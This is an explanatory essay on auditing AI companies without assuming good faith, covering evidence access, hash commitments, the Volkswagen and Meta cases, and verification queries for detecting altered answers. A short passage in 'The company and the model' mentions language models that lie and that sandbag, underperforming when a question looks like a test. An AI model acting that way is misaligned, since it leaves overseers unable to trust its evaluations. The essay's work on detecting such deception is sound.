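# Auditing AI companies without assuming good faith: how to verify the information a company supplies

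## What an AI audit relies on and who supplies it

In an AI audit, someone other than the company checks the company's claims about an AI system against evidence. The auditor reports the result to people who cannot check the claims themselves, such as customers, regulators, investors, or applicants the system turned down. The practice borrows from older ones, such as accountants checking a firm's books for its shareholders and the US Environmental Protection Agency checking car makers' fuel economy figures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the laws that now require similar checks of AI. New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms.

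*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate or that it meets a given standard.

Much of what is called auditing does not meet this standard. Cen and Alur distinguish between internal auditors, whom an organisation picks from its own staff, external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators and journalists, whom it does not hire. A competent internal auditor may still go easy on colleagues for fear of seeming to slow them down, which Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) gives as one reason for using outsiders. According to *A Chain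 Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that look at how AI components work together in larger systems, most lacked an external, independent auditor, and over half of the documents did not specify the auditor's role.

Using an outside auditor addresses doubts about the auditor but not about the evidence, because the company still holds nearly all of it.

### One audit from start to finish

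Suppose a lender uses a classifier, a program that takes an applicant's details and returns either "approve" or "decline". The lender states that its approval rates for men and women differ by at most ten percentage points. A consumer agency sends an auditor to check this claim.

The auditor tests the lender's system on a chosen set of applications, called the audit set. The lender's own past applications are the most realistic source, but the lender decides which ones to hand over, and the choice of data can affect the result. For example, New York's hiring rules, as Cen and Alur describe them, require historical data from the tool's real use but let an audit leave out whole time periods if someone discloses the choice. The rules also forbid guessing a person's race or sex, so the audit doesn't count anyone whose details the employer never recorded. An auditor can avoid the lender's files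 by inventing applications or recruiting volunteers, but these may not resemble real applicants. *P2NIA* (2025), a paper on auditing without access to a platform's internals, shows that the error in the measured gap between groups can grow in proportion to the mismatch.

Next, the auditor submits the audit set through an interface that the lender runs, and the lender returns a decision for each applicant. The decisions don't show which program produced them. A company can run a fair model and still answer the auditor with a different one, so *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) treats the lender's honesty as a separate question from the model's fairness.

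Only now does the auditor calculate anything. The quantity is the demographic parity gap, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In the notation of Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, with men as group 1 and women as group 0:

p₁ = approved men ÷ all men in the audit set

p₀ = approved women ÷ all women in the audit set

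d = p₁ − p₀

The classifier passes if |d| ≤ ε, where ε is the tolerance, here 0.10. Suppose the audit set holds 200 men and 200 women and, according to the lender's answers, the classifier approves 120 of the men and 98 of the women. Then p₁ is 0.60, p₀ is 0.49 and d is 0.11, so the classifier fails by one percentage point.

One more approved woman moves p₀ by 1/200, or half a percentage point. If the lender had changed two of its 400 answers, both for women, from decline to approve, the gap would have been 0.10 and the lender would have passed. If the 400 are a random draw from all applicants, the usual 95 per cent margin of error on the gap is nearly ten points either way, so no statistical test on the gap alone could detect this one-point change.

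The result of an audit can depend on which measure is chosen. US employment regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's. The lender's answers satisfy it, since 0.49 ÷ 0.60 is about 0.82. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, describe a small parity gap as something like a stronger version of this rule. That fits the example but is not always true, since approval rates of 5 and 1 per cent differ by only four points, yet the lower is a fifth of the higher. Other measures compare error rates between groups, such as the share of good borrowers in each group that the lender refused. For those, the auditor needs to know who repaid, but the lender holds that record too, and only for the people it accepted. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own metrics instead of confirming ones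 that the company has already picked.

The report comes last. It describes the system that responded on the day of the test, and the lender can change that system the next day.

The lender wrote the claim, held the realistic data, ran the interface and returned the answers, and it controls what happens afterwards. The auditor did the arithmetic. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI agents, grades an audit's evidence by the weakest record on which the conclusion depends. By that standard, flawless arithmetic doesn't strengthen the evidence if the lender's answers are doubtful.

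### How far inside the auditor can see

The auditor in this example had black-box access, meaning they could only choose inputs and observe outputs. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. White-box access adds the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour, and its activations, which are the intermediate values it computes on the way to each answer. There are many levels of access in between. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) orders them from seeing only the decision, to seeing the raw score behind it, to seeing the model's layers, from the last back to the first.

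Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, add their own category, outside-the-box access, for the material around the model: source code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests. Researchers define white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues exclude training data from it, Brundage and colleagues include it, and Cen and Alur include source code but usually leave out the data. An audit report that claims "white-box access" therefore needs to state exactly what the auditor had access to.

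Cen and Alur argue that black-box access should be the minimum in any audit, because it yields evidence about the particular system that people will use. A human hiring manager can misreport her preferences to an auditor, they write, whereas the results of querying an AI system are guaranteed to match how it would behave in practice. That is true of the system itself, but its answers pass through the company before they reach the auditor. Godinot and colleagues model a company that leaves its classifier unchanged and flips some of the answers before the auditor sees them. Deeper access does not solve this problem by itself, because the company also supplies the model's weights.

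### What the company hands over

Brundage and colleagues list several dozen sources an auditor might use, from query interfaces to board minutes and informal conversations with employees. For most purposes, these fall into seven kinds. An auditor can check whether each item is authentic (it is what the company says it is), complete (nothing relevant is missing), representative (it resembles the people and conditions the claim covers) and current (it still describes the system in use). The table gives the question that is usually most urgent for each kind.

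| Supplied item | What it can show | Question to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to test questions | How the system treats chosen inputs | Authentic: did the system that serves customers produce them? |
| Datasets | Whom the system learned from or judged | Complete: which records are missing, and who removed them? |
| The model | Its behaviour on any input, and its inner workings | Current: is this the version that customers use today? |
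| Code and training history | How the company built the model | Complete: how many other models did the company train and drop? |
| Explanations | The reasons given for decisions | Representative: do they hold for cases that the company did not pick? |
| Logs | What the system and its operators did, and when | Complete: do they cover the whole period? |
| Staff statements | Intentions, responsibilities, everyday practice | Representative: would other teams describe the same practice? |

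An auditor cannot determine how a system behaves from any single row of the table. For the middle rows, Cen and Alur explain that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on design choices and chance, and so can the same training procedure. Auditors can still learn things from these items that testing would miss. Around 2017, one objective in Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave an emotional "reaction" five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally spread emotional content. The company did not detect the problem until 2019. Cen and Alur suggest that an auditor who had examined the objectives earlier might have pushed Facebook to justify the choice.

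Genuine information can also become outdated. Godinot and colleagues describe a 2020 study of polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for a subtler case, in which the model file stays the same but the settings around it change, such as a filter, a routing rule or, at the lender, the score needed for approval.

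Financial auditors also depend on their clients, but they have the large advantage of outside evidence. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) describes audits in which some files come from the client and others from third parties, such as banks and the client's customers. If the books show a balance of a million dollars, the bank can confirm it. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) explains that auditing standards value such corroboration because evidence from different sources is harder to distort, by accident or on purpose, than evidence from a single source. An AI auditor often has no third party comparable to a bank. However, the lender's rejected applicants keep their letters, and anyone can try a product that is open to the public.

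### Commitments

Sometimes an auditor only needs to know that a file has not changed since an earlier date. A commitment, which is a short code that fixes the file's content, can show this with little computation. It is usually made with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a code of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, gives 64 characters. Changing the word "hello" to "Hello" changes the start of its code from 2cf24dba to 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code as the first.

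On the day of the audit, the lender can compute the hash of its model file and give the auditor the 64-character result while keeping the file itself. If a regulator demands the file a year later, the auditor runs the same hash function on whatever the lender produces. If the hashes match, the two files are identical. A mismatch means that something changed, but it doesn't show what. When the content is easy to guess, such as a single approve or decline, the auditor could hash both possibilities and see which one matches. To prevent this, the lender attaches a long random string before hashing and reveals it later.

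A company can hash a false file as easily as a true one. The hash commitment shows that the company hasn't changed the file since committing to it, but not that the file was accurate or that customers ever used that model. Because a commitment only rules out later changes, it matters when the company makes it. In the protocol of Godinot and colleagues, the company answers a long list of test questions and sends the auditor a digest, a code computed from all its answers, before the auditor retrieves any of them, so it cannot revise an answer partway through. Zero-knowledge proofs and trusted hardware aim to go further by providing evidence of what a computer actually did with the file.

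### Error, selection and falsification

Information can be wrong because somebody made a mistake. *FinancialAuditBench* treats errors and omissions in client files as routine problems that the auditor finds and asks the client to correct. In AI research, Godinot and colleagues mention platform data whose errors undermined published academic work. There is no reason to expect mistakes to favour the company every time, and the company usually has no reason to defend them.

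Favourable selection is harder to see, because each item can be true. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) use the example of lending, where many models predict repayment about equally well but disagree about particular people. If L* is the error of the best model, they count any model f with error L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L* as near-equal, where ε is now the tolerated loss of accuracy. A lender who wants to refuse a certain applicant can train many such models and keep one that refuses her. The model's code and data are genuine, and anyone who reruns them gets the same model. Only the discarded candidates would reveal the choice, so Chou and colleagues conclude that an auditor needs the code, the data and a search plan that the lender registered in advance.

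A company can also select what auditors see by deleting material they are likely to find. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report on Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching advertisements. According to the report, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted what it found. The library still showed real advertisements, but it gave a false picture of how many scams there were.

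Deliberate falsification means supplying something untrue, such as an altered answer, a substitute model or an edited log. It is not always clearly distinct from selection. Chou and colleagues also describe a lender who trains a model normally, then adjusts its parameters until one person's decision flips while the other scored predictions stay the same. The lender might call this "post-processing" in its paperwork. Black-box queries would not reveal the change, but the training code and data would, since an auditor could use them to reproduce the unedited model.

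Financial auditing has a separate standard for fraud, ISA 240, which the international standard-setter, the IAASB (2025), has revised for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Brundage and colleagues also distinguish error from deception in AI audits. They say that audits at the less demanding of their four AI Assurance Levels may catch errors but are less likely to catch intentional deception.

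### The company and the model

In an audit of a loan classifier, only the company could mislead the auditor, but a language model's replies can themselves be false. Goyal and colleagues treat these as two separate detection problems. In the first, the auditor must determine whether a developer reported a classifier's real response to a query or its response to some other input. In the second, the auditor receives a large language model's unaltered response and must decide whether it is a lie.

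Comparing the auditor's answers with those that ordinary customers receive will expose a company that doctors its replies to auditors, but not a model that gives everyone the same false reply. If the answers differ, the company may still be innocent, since some models behave differently when a question looks like a test; Brundage and colleagues want auditors to investigate "sandbagging", deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. Asking the model about its own conduct is a poor way to settle the question. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* places an AI agent's own account of what it did at the bottom of its scale of evidence.

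## Why auditors should not assume good faith

In the earlier example, the lender could have turned a fail into a pass by changing two of its 400 answers. An auditor who assumes good faith treats what a company supplies as true and complete unless something suggests otherwise, and so has no reason to look for such a change. Under the adversarial assumption, the auditor designs the audit so that its conclusion would hold even if the company tried to mislead.

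The case for the adversarial assumption holds even if most companies are honest. A pass is informative only if failing companies seldom get one. If they can easily produce passing evidence, they submit the same results as compliant companies, and the auditor learns little from a pass.

### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts a number on this. Suppose that 20 per cent of firms are non-compliant, and that an honestly run test passes 95 per cent of compliant firms and 10 per cent of non-compliant ones. With N for non-compliant and C for compliant:

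P(N | pass) = P(pass | N) × P(N) ÷ [P(pass | N) × P(N) + P(pass | C) × P(C)]

= 0.10 × 0.20 ÷ (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.80) = 0.02 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 2.6%

The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 firms. Of the 800 compliant firms, 760 pass, and of the 200 non-compliant firms, 20 pass. So 20 of the 780 firms that pass are non-compliant. A pass therefore cuts the chance that a firm is non-compliant from 20 per cent to about 2.6 per cent.

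Now suppose that half of the non-compliant firms can fake a pass and do. Those 100 firms all pass, along with 10 of the other 100 non-compliant firms. The compliant firms' results stay the same.

| Non-compliant firms that can fake a pass | Compliant firms that pass | Non-compliant firms that pass | Chance that a passing firm is non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 760 | 20 | 2.6% |
| One in ten | 760 | 38 | 4.8% |
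| Half | 760 | 110 | 12.6% |
| All | 760 | 200 | 20.8% |

In the last row, a firm that passes is slightly more likely to be non-compliant than it was before the test, because fakers always pass while 5 per cent of compliant firms fail by chance. All forty firms that fail are compliant.

A more accurate test would not solve this problem. Suppose the auditor improves the test until it passes only 1 per cent of the non-compliant firms that take it honestly. If nobody fakes, the chance that a passing firm is non-compliant falls from 2.6 to 0.3 per cent. If half of the non-compliant firms fake, it falls only from 12.6 to 11.7 per cent, because the improvement doesn't affect the fakers' results. Keeping the original test and adding a check that exposes 80 of the 100 fakers would instead reduce it from 12.6 to 3.8 per cent.

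These rates are invented, and a real auditor will rarely know the true ones. Two well-documented cases show that companies do sometimes work to pass the test instead of fixing the problem. They can't show how often this happens, because companies that did it without being caught would not appear in the record.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

A manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to sell a car model in the United States. Its application includes results from a laboratory test in which the car runs on rollers, following fixed, published patterns of speed over time called drive cycles.

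In its 2017 plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen admitted that it had cheated on U.S. emissions tests. Around 2006, supervisors realised that the company could not design a diesel engine that would both meet stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful exhaust gases, and attract enough buyers. Their engineers wrote software that recognised the standard driving patterns used in the tests. During a test, the car kept its emissions within the limit. On the road, the software made the emissions controls much less effective, and emissions sometimes reached 35 times the limit. When some engineers objected, a supervisor decided to continue and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

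The laboratory results were genuine measurements, so checking them more carefully would not have helped. The evidence was the difference between emissions in the laboratory and on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment and driven over five routes in California. One car exceeded the emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. Both were under the limit in the standard test at a laboratory of the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator. The second car averaged 0.016 grams per kilometre in that test and 0.26 grams on a drive of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State.

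The researchers had ruled out some innocent explanations. They had scanned the cars for fault codes, found none, and started the road tests with warm engines, which normally emit less than cold ones. They also warned against generalising from three cars. The third car stayed at or below the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times the limit on hilly rural roads, so a high reading on the road did not prove cheating.

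The regulators still had to find out why the other two behaved as they did, and Volkswagen misled them for more than a year. According to the plea agreement, supervisors chose to conceal the software "while appearing to cooperate". Staff offered repairs and blamed driving patterns and technical problems. In August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told California officials that the cars treated emissions differently on the rollers. The EPA and California announced the violation the following month. The California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* reports that it involved about 482,000 cars, with emissions up to 40 times the standard.

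A smaller episode in the same agreement more closely resembles an audit that relies on good faith. In January 2015, when the road results were already public, California refused to certify a larger Audi engine until Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, confirmed that the engine did not have the same problem. Audi employees gave that assurance on 24 March, and California relied on it to approve the cars the next day. Those cars also contained software that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road.

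### Meta and the Japanese regulators' searches

Unlike Volkswagen, Meta did remove some of the harm in the Ad Library case, the earlier example of selection. Reuters reported the case in December 2025, based on internal company documents, and Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026) reprints the full account.

Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff estimated that doing so worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue from advertisers it would have to block. They also noticed that Japanese regulators searched the Ad Library as a "simple test" of how well Meta was dealing with scams. Meta began deleting scam advertisements, and within a few months, according to one memo, staff found fewer than 100 in a week and none on the last four days. The documents describe the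 aim as making such content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not impose the requirement, though the report doesn't establish that the deletions were the reason. Meta later built keyword lists for other countries.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters that removing scam advertisements from the library was not misleading, because the company also removed them from its platforms. He said staff check the library because fewer scams there mean fewer scams on the platform. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50 per cent in a year, and he disputed that Meta had tried to weaken regulation.

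Stone is right that the deletions protected people from those advertisements, but a cleaner library is weaker evidence that the whole platform has fewer scams. Suppose that 10,000 scam advertisements are running and the regulators' usual search terms find 300 of them. If Meta deletes those 300, the regulators' count falls to zero while the true number falls by 3 per cent. The searches stopped being a reasonable sample once Meta began deleting the advertisements they found. The drop in user reports would be better evidence, since it doesn't depend on anyone's search terms, but it is also Meta's own figure.

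Journalists learned of this tactic from leaked documents; no regulator's measurement uncovered it. Regulators could have varied their search terms or compared the results with a source outside Meta's control, such as victims' reports to the police. According to the same Reuters account, Singapore's police said in February 2024 that more than 90 per cent of social media fraud victims there had encountered the scam on Facebook or Instagram.

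European regulators have since examined the platforms themselves. *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (ABC News, 2026) reports a preliminary finding that Meta broke the Digital Services Act, after an investigation that found millions of deceptive advertisements. Meta rejects the finding, which concerns its handling of scams in Europe, not the Japanese searches.

### Professional scepticism in financial auditing

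Financial auditors have long had to decide how far to trust the people they audit. Their standards require an attitude of professional scepticism, which ISA 200, the IAASB's general international standard, defines as a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence.

Auditing researchers distinguish two ways of not assuming good faith. An auditor with a neutral stance assumes neither that managers are honest nor that they are dishonest, and judges by the evidence. An auditor with a presumptive-doubt stance assumes some dishonesty or carelessness until the evidence shows otherwise, and so requires more evidence before accepting a claim.

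Current standards are close to the neutral stance. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the auditors of listed companies in the United States. Its standard AS 1000, which applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, requires auditors not to assume that management is honest or dishonest, and not to rely on evidence that is less than persuasive. Under ISA 200, auditors may not accept weaker evidence even if they believe managers are honest.

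Under both sets of standards, managers also sign a letter at the end of an audit confirming, among other things, that they have given the auditor all the relevant information. ISA 580 treats this letter as necessary evidence that is never sufficient by itself, and under the PCAOB's AS 2805 it is no substitute for the auditor's other procedures. If California had followed this rule with Audi, it would have recorded the employees' assurance and then tested the cars.

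The standards lean towards presumptive doubt where the risk of fraud is greatest. Auditors must presume a risk of fraud in how a company records its revenue, unless they can justify setting the presumption aside. They must also test accounting entries for signs of manipulation at every client, however trustworthy its managers seem, because managers at any company can override its controls. Elsewhere the standards still allow some good faith. For example, ISA 200's guidance has long let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them.

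The two stances correspond to different prior probabilities in Bayes' rule. Suppose a doubtful auditor thinks that half of all firms are non-compliant, instead of a fifth. If the test is run honestly, a pass lowers the probability that the firm is non-compliant from 50 to 9.5 per cent. If every non-compliant firm can fake a pass, the probability is still about 51 per cent afterwards. Starting with more suspicion makes the auditor harder to satisfy, but it doesn't make the pass more informative. The adversarial assumption concerns how often a non-compliant firm would pass, which is a separate term in the formula. An auditor can therefore be neutral about a company's honesty and still refuse evidence that a dishonest company could easily have produced.

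### Objections

Checking costs money, though sometimes not much. The West Virginia researchers received about $69,387 for the road-test project, after proposing a budget of about $193,662 with several options, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The penalties that followed, reported in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty & Pay $4.3 Billion*, were about 60,000 times the award. But this comparison uses a check that found something, and most checks on honest firms will cost money and find nothing.

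An AI auditor may be unable to guard against deception, however much it spends. Anyone with a car and measuring equipment can road-test the car, but an AI company usually keeps its model on its own computers, so auditors depend on the company for access. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, of which only the highest would let auditors rule out significant deception. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, and recommend the first as a baseline for the most capable systems and the second as a near-term goal for leading developers.

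Random spot checks cost less than checking every firm, but they may reduce doubt only slightly. In the example where half of the non-compliant firms fake, suppose the auditor checks a random quarter of firms, using the check that catches 80 per cent of fakers. This exposes 20 of the 100 fakers, and the chance that a firm that passes is non-compliant falls only from 12.6 to 10.6 per cent. Spot checks are worth much more if the prospect of one deters firms from faking, which depends on the penalty.

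The objection that suspicion discourages cooperation is harder to answer. Financial auditors and car regulators have legal authority, whereas AI developers usually grant deep access voluntarily, through individual contracts. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessments. A company that finds an auditor too suspicious may offer less access or hire someone else. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, recalls that banks did this before the 2008 crash with the credit-rating agencies they paid. Staff may also become guarded and answer only through lawyers, so the auditor misses casual remarks that would have shown where to look.

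Candour did matter in the Volkswagen case, since an employee's disclosure preceded the company's formal admission. But it came about 17 months after Volkswagen staff learned of the road results, and only after regulators had asked increasingly specific questions, run more tests and threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models. Until then, Volkswagen had appeared cooperative while hiding the cause of those results. Trust doesn't guarantee access either. Godinot and colleagues cite platforms that repeatedly delayed giving researchers data they had promised. An auditor without legal powers may still have to accept a limited audit, but can say in the report which conclusions depend on the company's word.

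Suspicion may also be unfair to honest firms, since any check will sometimes flag an innocent one. Suppose the check that exposes 80 per cent of fakers also flags 2 per cent of the compliant firms that passed, or about 15 firms. If there are 100 fakers, it flags 80, and about one flagged firm in six is innocent. If there are only 10, it flags 8, and nearly two-thirds of the flagged firms are innocent. A flag therefore justifies an investigation but does not prove fraud.

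Assuming good faith is also unfair to honest firms. If every non-compliant firm can fake a pass, any firm that fails is compliant, and the compliant firms that pass hold a certificate that gives customers no reason to prefer them. Honest firms benefit from a check that their dishonest competitors can't pass.

### Checking everyone

A common reply to the last two objections is that checking every company in the same way accuses none of them. US regulators took this approach after the Volkswagen case. Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015) reports that the EPA wrote to vehicle manufacturers that it was adding checks for possible defeat devices, the legal term for software like Volkswagen's, to its own testing.

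Uniform checks also catch honest mistakes. Suppose the lender's test interface still uses last year's approval score because someone forgot to update it. An auditor who compares the interface's answers with the letters that real applicants received will find the mismatch, and the lender has reason to welcome the discovery. The auditor doesn't have to decide whether to suspect carelessness or fraud, because the check is the same for both.

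Uniform checks fail if companies can predict them. Volkswagen's software could cheat the federal emissions test because the drive cycles were published and the same for every car. Meta could prepare for the Japanese searches because it could see the terms that people used. Auditors can apply the same rule to every company, such as a comparison with what real customers receive, and still vary the cases, dates and questions without notice. Uniform checks also cost a small firm proportionately more than a large one, so a regulator may need to scale them to the harm a system could do.

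Uniform checks also don't determine what the auditor should do after finding a discrepancy. At that point the auditor is asking one company about one problem, and the company may well feel accused. Brundage and colleagues want companies to have a structured opportunity to correct factual errors, without undue influence over the conclusions. This protects the lender with the outdated score, which can show when the setting changed and let the auditor run the comparison again. Volkswagen used a similar opportunity to supply false explanations, so the auditor has to check a company's corrections as carefully as the original evidence.

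## Altered answers to test questions, and how an auditor can detect them

In the lender's audit, an altered decision looks the same as a genuine one, because each is only "approve" or "decline". Godinot and colleagues treat this kind of audit as a two-player game. The auditor chooses the questions, and the company runs its model on them but can report any answers it likes. An unfair company wins if its reported answers pass the audit while its customers still receive the model's real decisions.

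To cheat in this way, the company has to recognise the auditor's questions, know which group each applicant belongs to, and know how the auditor will measure fairness. Companies can usually do all three. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) point out that regulators generally have to announce an audit in advance, and that a company can infer an applicant's gender from a name. They add that demographic parity is the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because it depends only on the decisions and not on whether they were correct.

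*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* proves that an auditor who sees only the company's own answers cannot detect a manipulation that brings them within the test's tolerance. For any set of audit questions, if no combination of answers passes the test, every company fails, however fair its model. If some combination passes, an unfair company can return it, and the auditor sees answers that a fair company might have given. Asking more questions doesn't help, because the company answers those too. The auditor needs some information that the company doesn't control.

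### How few answers have to change

As with the lender's 200 women, each changed answer moves a group's approval rate by one divided by the size of the group. A change therefore has the most effect in the smaller group, where it moves the gap by 1/n_min, with n_min standing for the size of that group. If the true gap on the audit set is d and the tolerance is ε, the company has to remove an excess of |d| − ε. The number of changes, m, is then at least:

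m ≥ (|d| − ε) × n_min, rounded up to a whole number

For the lender's 400 applications, this gives 0.01 × 200 = 2 changes, as in the earlier example. Godinot and colleagues use the same figures. In an audit of 8,000 applications, half of them from women, the lender would need 0.01 × 4,000 = 40 changes. In both cases the lender alters one answer in 200. In a balanced audit set, this share is half the excess, however many questions the auditor asks.

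Unbalanced audit sets are easier to manipulate. If the lender's gap exceeds the tolerance by ten points, the lender has to change 20 answers in a balanced set of 400 applications, but only four if 40 of the 400 applicants are women. An auditor can avoid this by including equal numbers from each group, if enough applicants from the smaller group are available.

The formula gives a minimum, which the lender can reach only if it can overwrite individual answers and the smaller group has enough decisions that could change in the right direction. As Godinot and colleagues note, a company that had to retrain its model to produce the false answers might need to change more of them.

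### Questions whose answers the auditor already knows

The auditor can mix verification queries into the audit set. These are test inputs whose true outputs the auditor already knows from another source, and some papers call them "canaries". If the lender's reply to one differs from the known output, the auditor has detected an alteration.

Suppose the company changes m of its n answers and can't tell the verification queries from the rest. The chance that it has altered any particular one is m/n. In practice, a company may recognise some of them and answer those truthfully. Godinot and colleagues allow for this with a number q, the probability that the company cannot distinguish a verification query from an ordinary question. The chance that a single query exposes the manipulation is then qm/n, and the chance that it doesn't is 1 − qm/n. If the auditor uses k such queries, the chance that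 all of them miss is the second number multiplied by itself k times. So:

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k

In the audit of 8,000 applications, the lender changes 40 answers. A verification query about a changed answer exposes the change with probability q = 0.8, so each verification query has a 0.8 × 40 ÷ 8,000 = 0.004 chance of catching the lender. With 50 queries, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.996^50, or about 18 per cent.

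Disguising the queries better helps only a little. If the company could recognise none of the 50 queries (q = 1), the chance of detection would rise to 22 per cent. If it could recognise half of them, the chance would fall to 12 per cent, and if it could recognise them all, the auditor could not catch it with any number of queries. Sending more queries helps more, but the auditor would need 173 for a 50 per cent chance of detection and about 750 for a 95 per cent chance.

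Godinot and colleagues applied both formulas to models they trained on three public datasets. One holds records of credit-card clients and whether they defaulted. COMPAS holds US criminal records that researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. HateDay holds social media posts labelled for hate speech, and its groups are languages. In each case the company hides half of its true gap. The detection rates below are calculated from the formula with q at 0.8, not measured in tests on real companies.

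| Dataset and groups | True gap | Questions | Smaller group | Answers changed | Detection with 5 verification queries | Detection with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit cards, gender | 0.028 | 6,750 | 2,675 | 38 | 2.2% | 20.2% |
| COMPAS, race | 0.164 | 1,389 | 473 | 39 | 10.7% | 67.9% |
| COMPAS, gender | 0.148 | 1,389 | 264 | 20 | 5.6% | 44.0% |
| HateDay, language | 0.008 | 18,225 | 1,519 | 7 | 0.15% | 1.5% |

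The two COMPAS rows show the effect of unequal group sizes. The gaps are similar, but the smaller gender group is little more than half the size of the smaller racial group, so the company needs only about half as many changes and is much harder to catch. HateDay has the worst detection rates despite having by far the largest audit, because its gap and one of its groups are both small. The company could hide the gap by changing seven answers out of more than 18,000.

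The formula also treats every answer as equally likely to be altered. If the company concentrates its changes on cases where the auditor is unlikely to have outside information, the real chance of detection is lower. Godinot and colleagues include such possibilities in q, a "catch-all" parameter that nobody can measure in advance. The auditor can make detection more likely by hiding which questions count towards the result, because the company then has to change more answers.

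### Where known answers come from

Verification queries are scarce because the auditor has to know what the deployed system decided, rather than what it should have decided. Godinot and colleagues mention two sources, the company's public interface and crowdsourcing, in which many people each contribute a few answers.

A lender is unlikely to offer a public interface that returns decisions on invented applicants, so the auditor would have to find real applicants who kept their letters, persuade them to share their details, and hope the lender had not updated its model since. The lender also has those applications on file and could recognise them, which lowers q.

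Crowdsourcing works if people report the decisions they received. If they instead judge what the right decision would be, the auditor will mistake the model's ordinary errors for manipulation. The credit-card model in the table is right about 82 per cent of the time, so even a crowd that made no mistakes would contradict an honest company on about nine of 50 questions.

*Leveraging Imperfect Sources* offers a way to use a source that is sometimes wrong. The auditor counts the mismatches between the company's answers and the source, then compares the total with the number expected from the source's errors alone. If the source is right 94 per cent of the time and the auditor checks 50 answers, an honest company will show three mismatches on average. An auditor who flags companies with seven or more will flag about 3 per cent of honest companies by chance.

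This rule would rarely catch the lender's small manipulation. Altering one answer in 200 raises the expected number of mismatches only from 3 to 3.2, so the auditor would flag the lender about 4 per cent of the time, barely more often than an honest company. The auditor would flag a lender that altered one answer in ten about 62 per cent of the time. In the paper's simulation, which used US census data about income, the method reached a 70 per cent detection rate with 127 cross-checks among 750 queries. The auditor had to guess people's gender from their names and was right 94.2 per cent of the time.

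The estimate of the source's accuracy must be independent of the company, so the paper recommends that auditors base it on outside material, such as censuses and surveys. If the lender convinced the auditor that the source was wrong 15 per cent of the time, seven or eight mismatches in 50 would look normal, and altered answers could pass as errors in the source.

### Detection from prior knowledge

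An auditor may know what a plausible set of decisions looks like without knowing how the system decided any particular case. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues define the auditor's prior as the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect, given the task. The auditor flags the company as manipulative if its answers are fair but no model in that set could have produced them.

The method assumes that the set contains the company's real model, so that the auditor never accuses an honest company. It also assumes that the set contains at least one fair model, since otherwise the auditor could conclude that the company was unfair without testing it.

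Garcia Bourrée and colleagues build the set of plausible models from labelled records that the auditor collects independently. A model counts as plausible if its error rate on those records is below a limit, τ. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 past applications, 500 of them from women, and knows who repaid. Good models disagree with such records about 15 per cent of the time, so the auditor sets τ at 20 per cent. The lender's real model makes 150 errors, so the lender can add nearly 50 more and still pass. Changing the answers for 50 women moves the women's approval rate by ten points. With a five-point margin on the error rate, the lender can therefore hide a gap of almost ten points between men's and women's approval rates, and more if some of the changes happen to correct the model's mistakes.

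The auditor could lower τ, but an honest lender with a slightly worse model would then fail. Repayment is hard to predict, so honest lenders' models will differ in accuracy, and τ has to allow for that.

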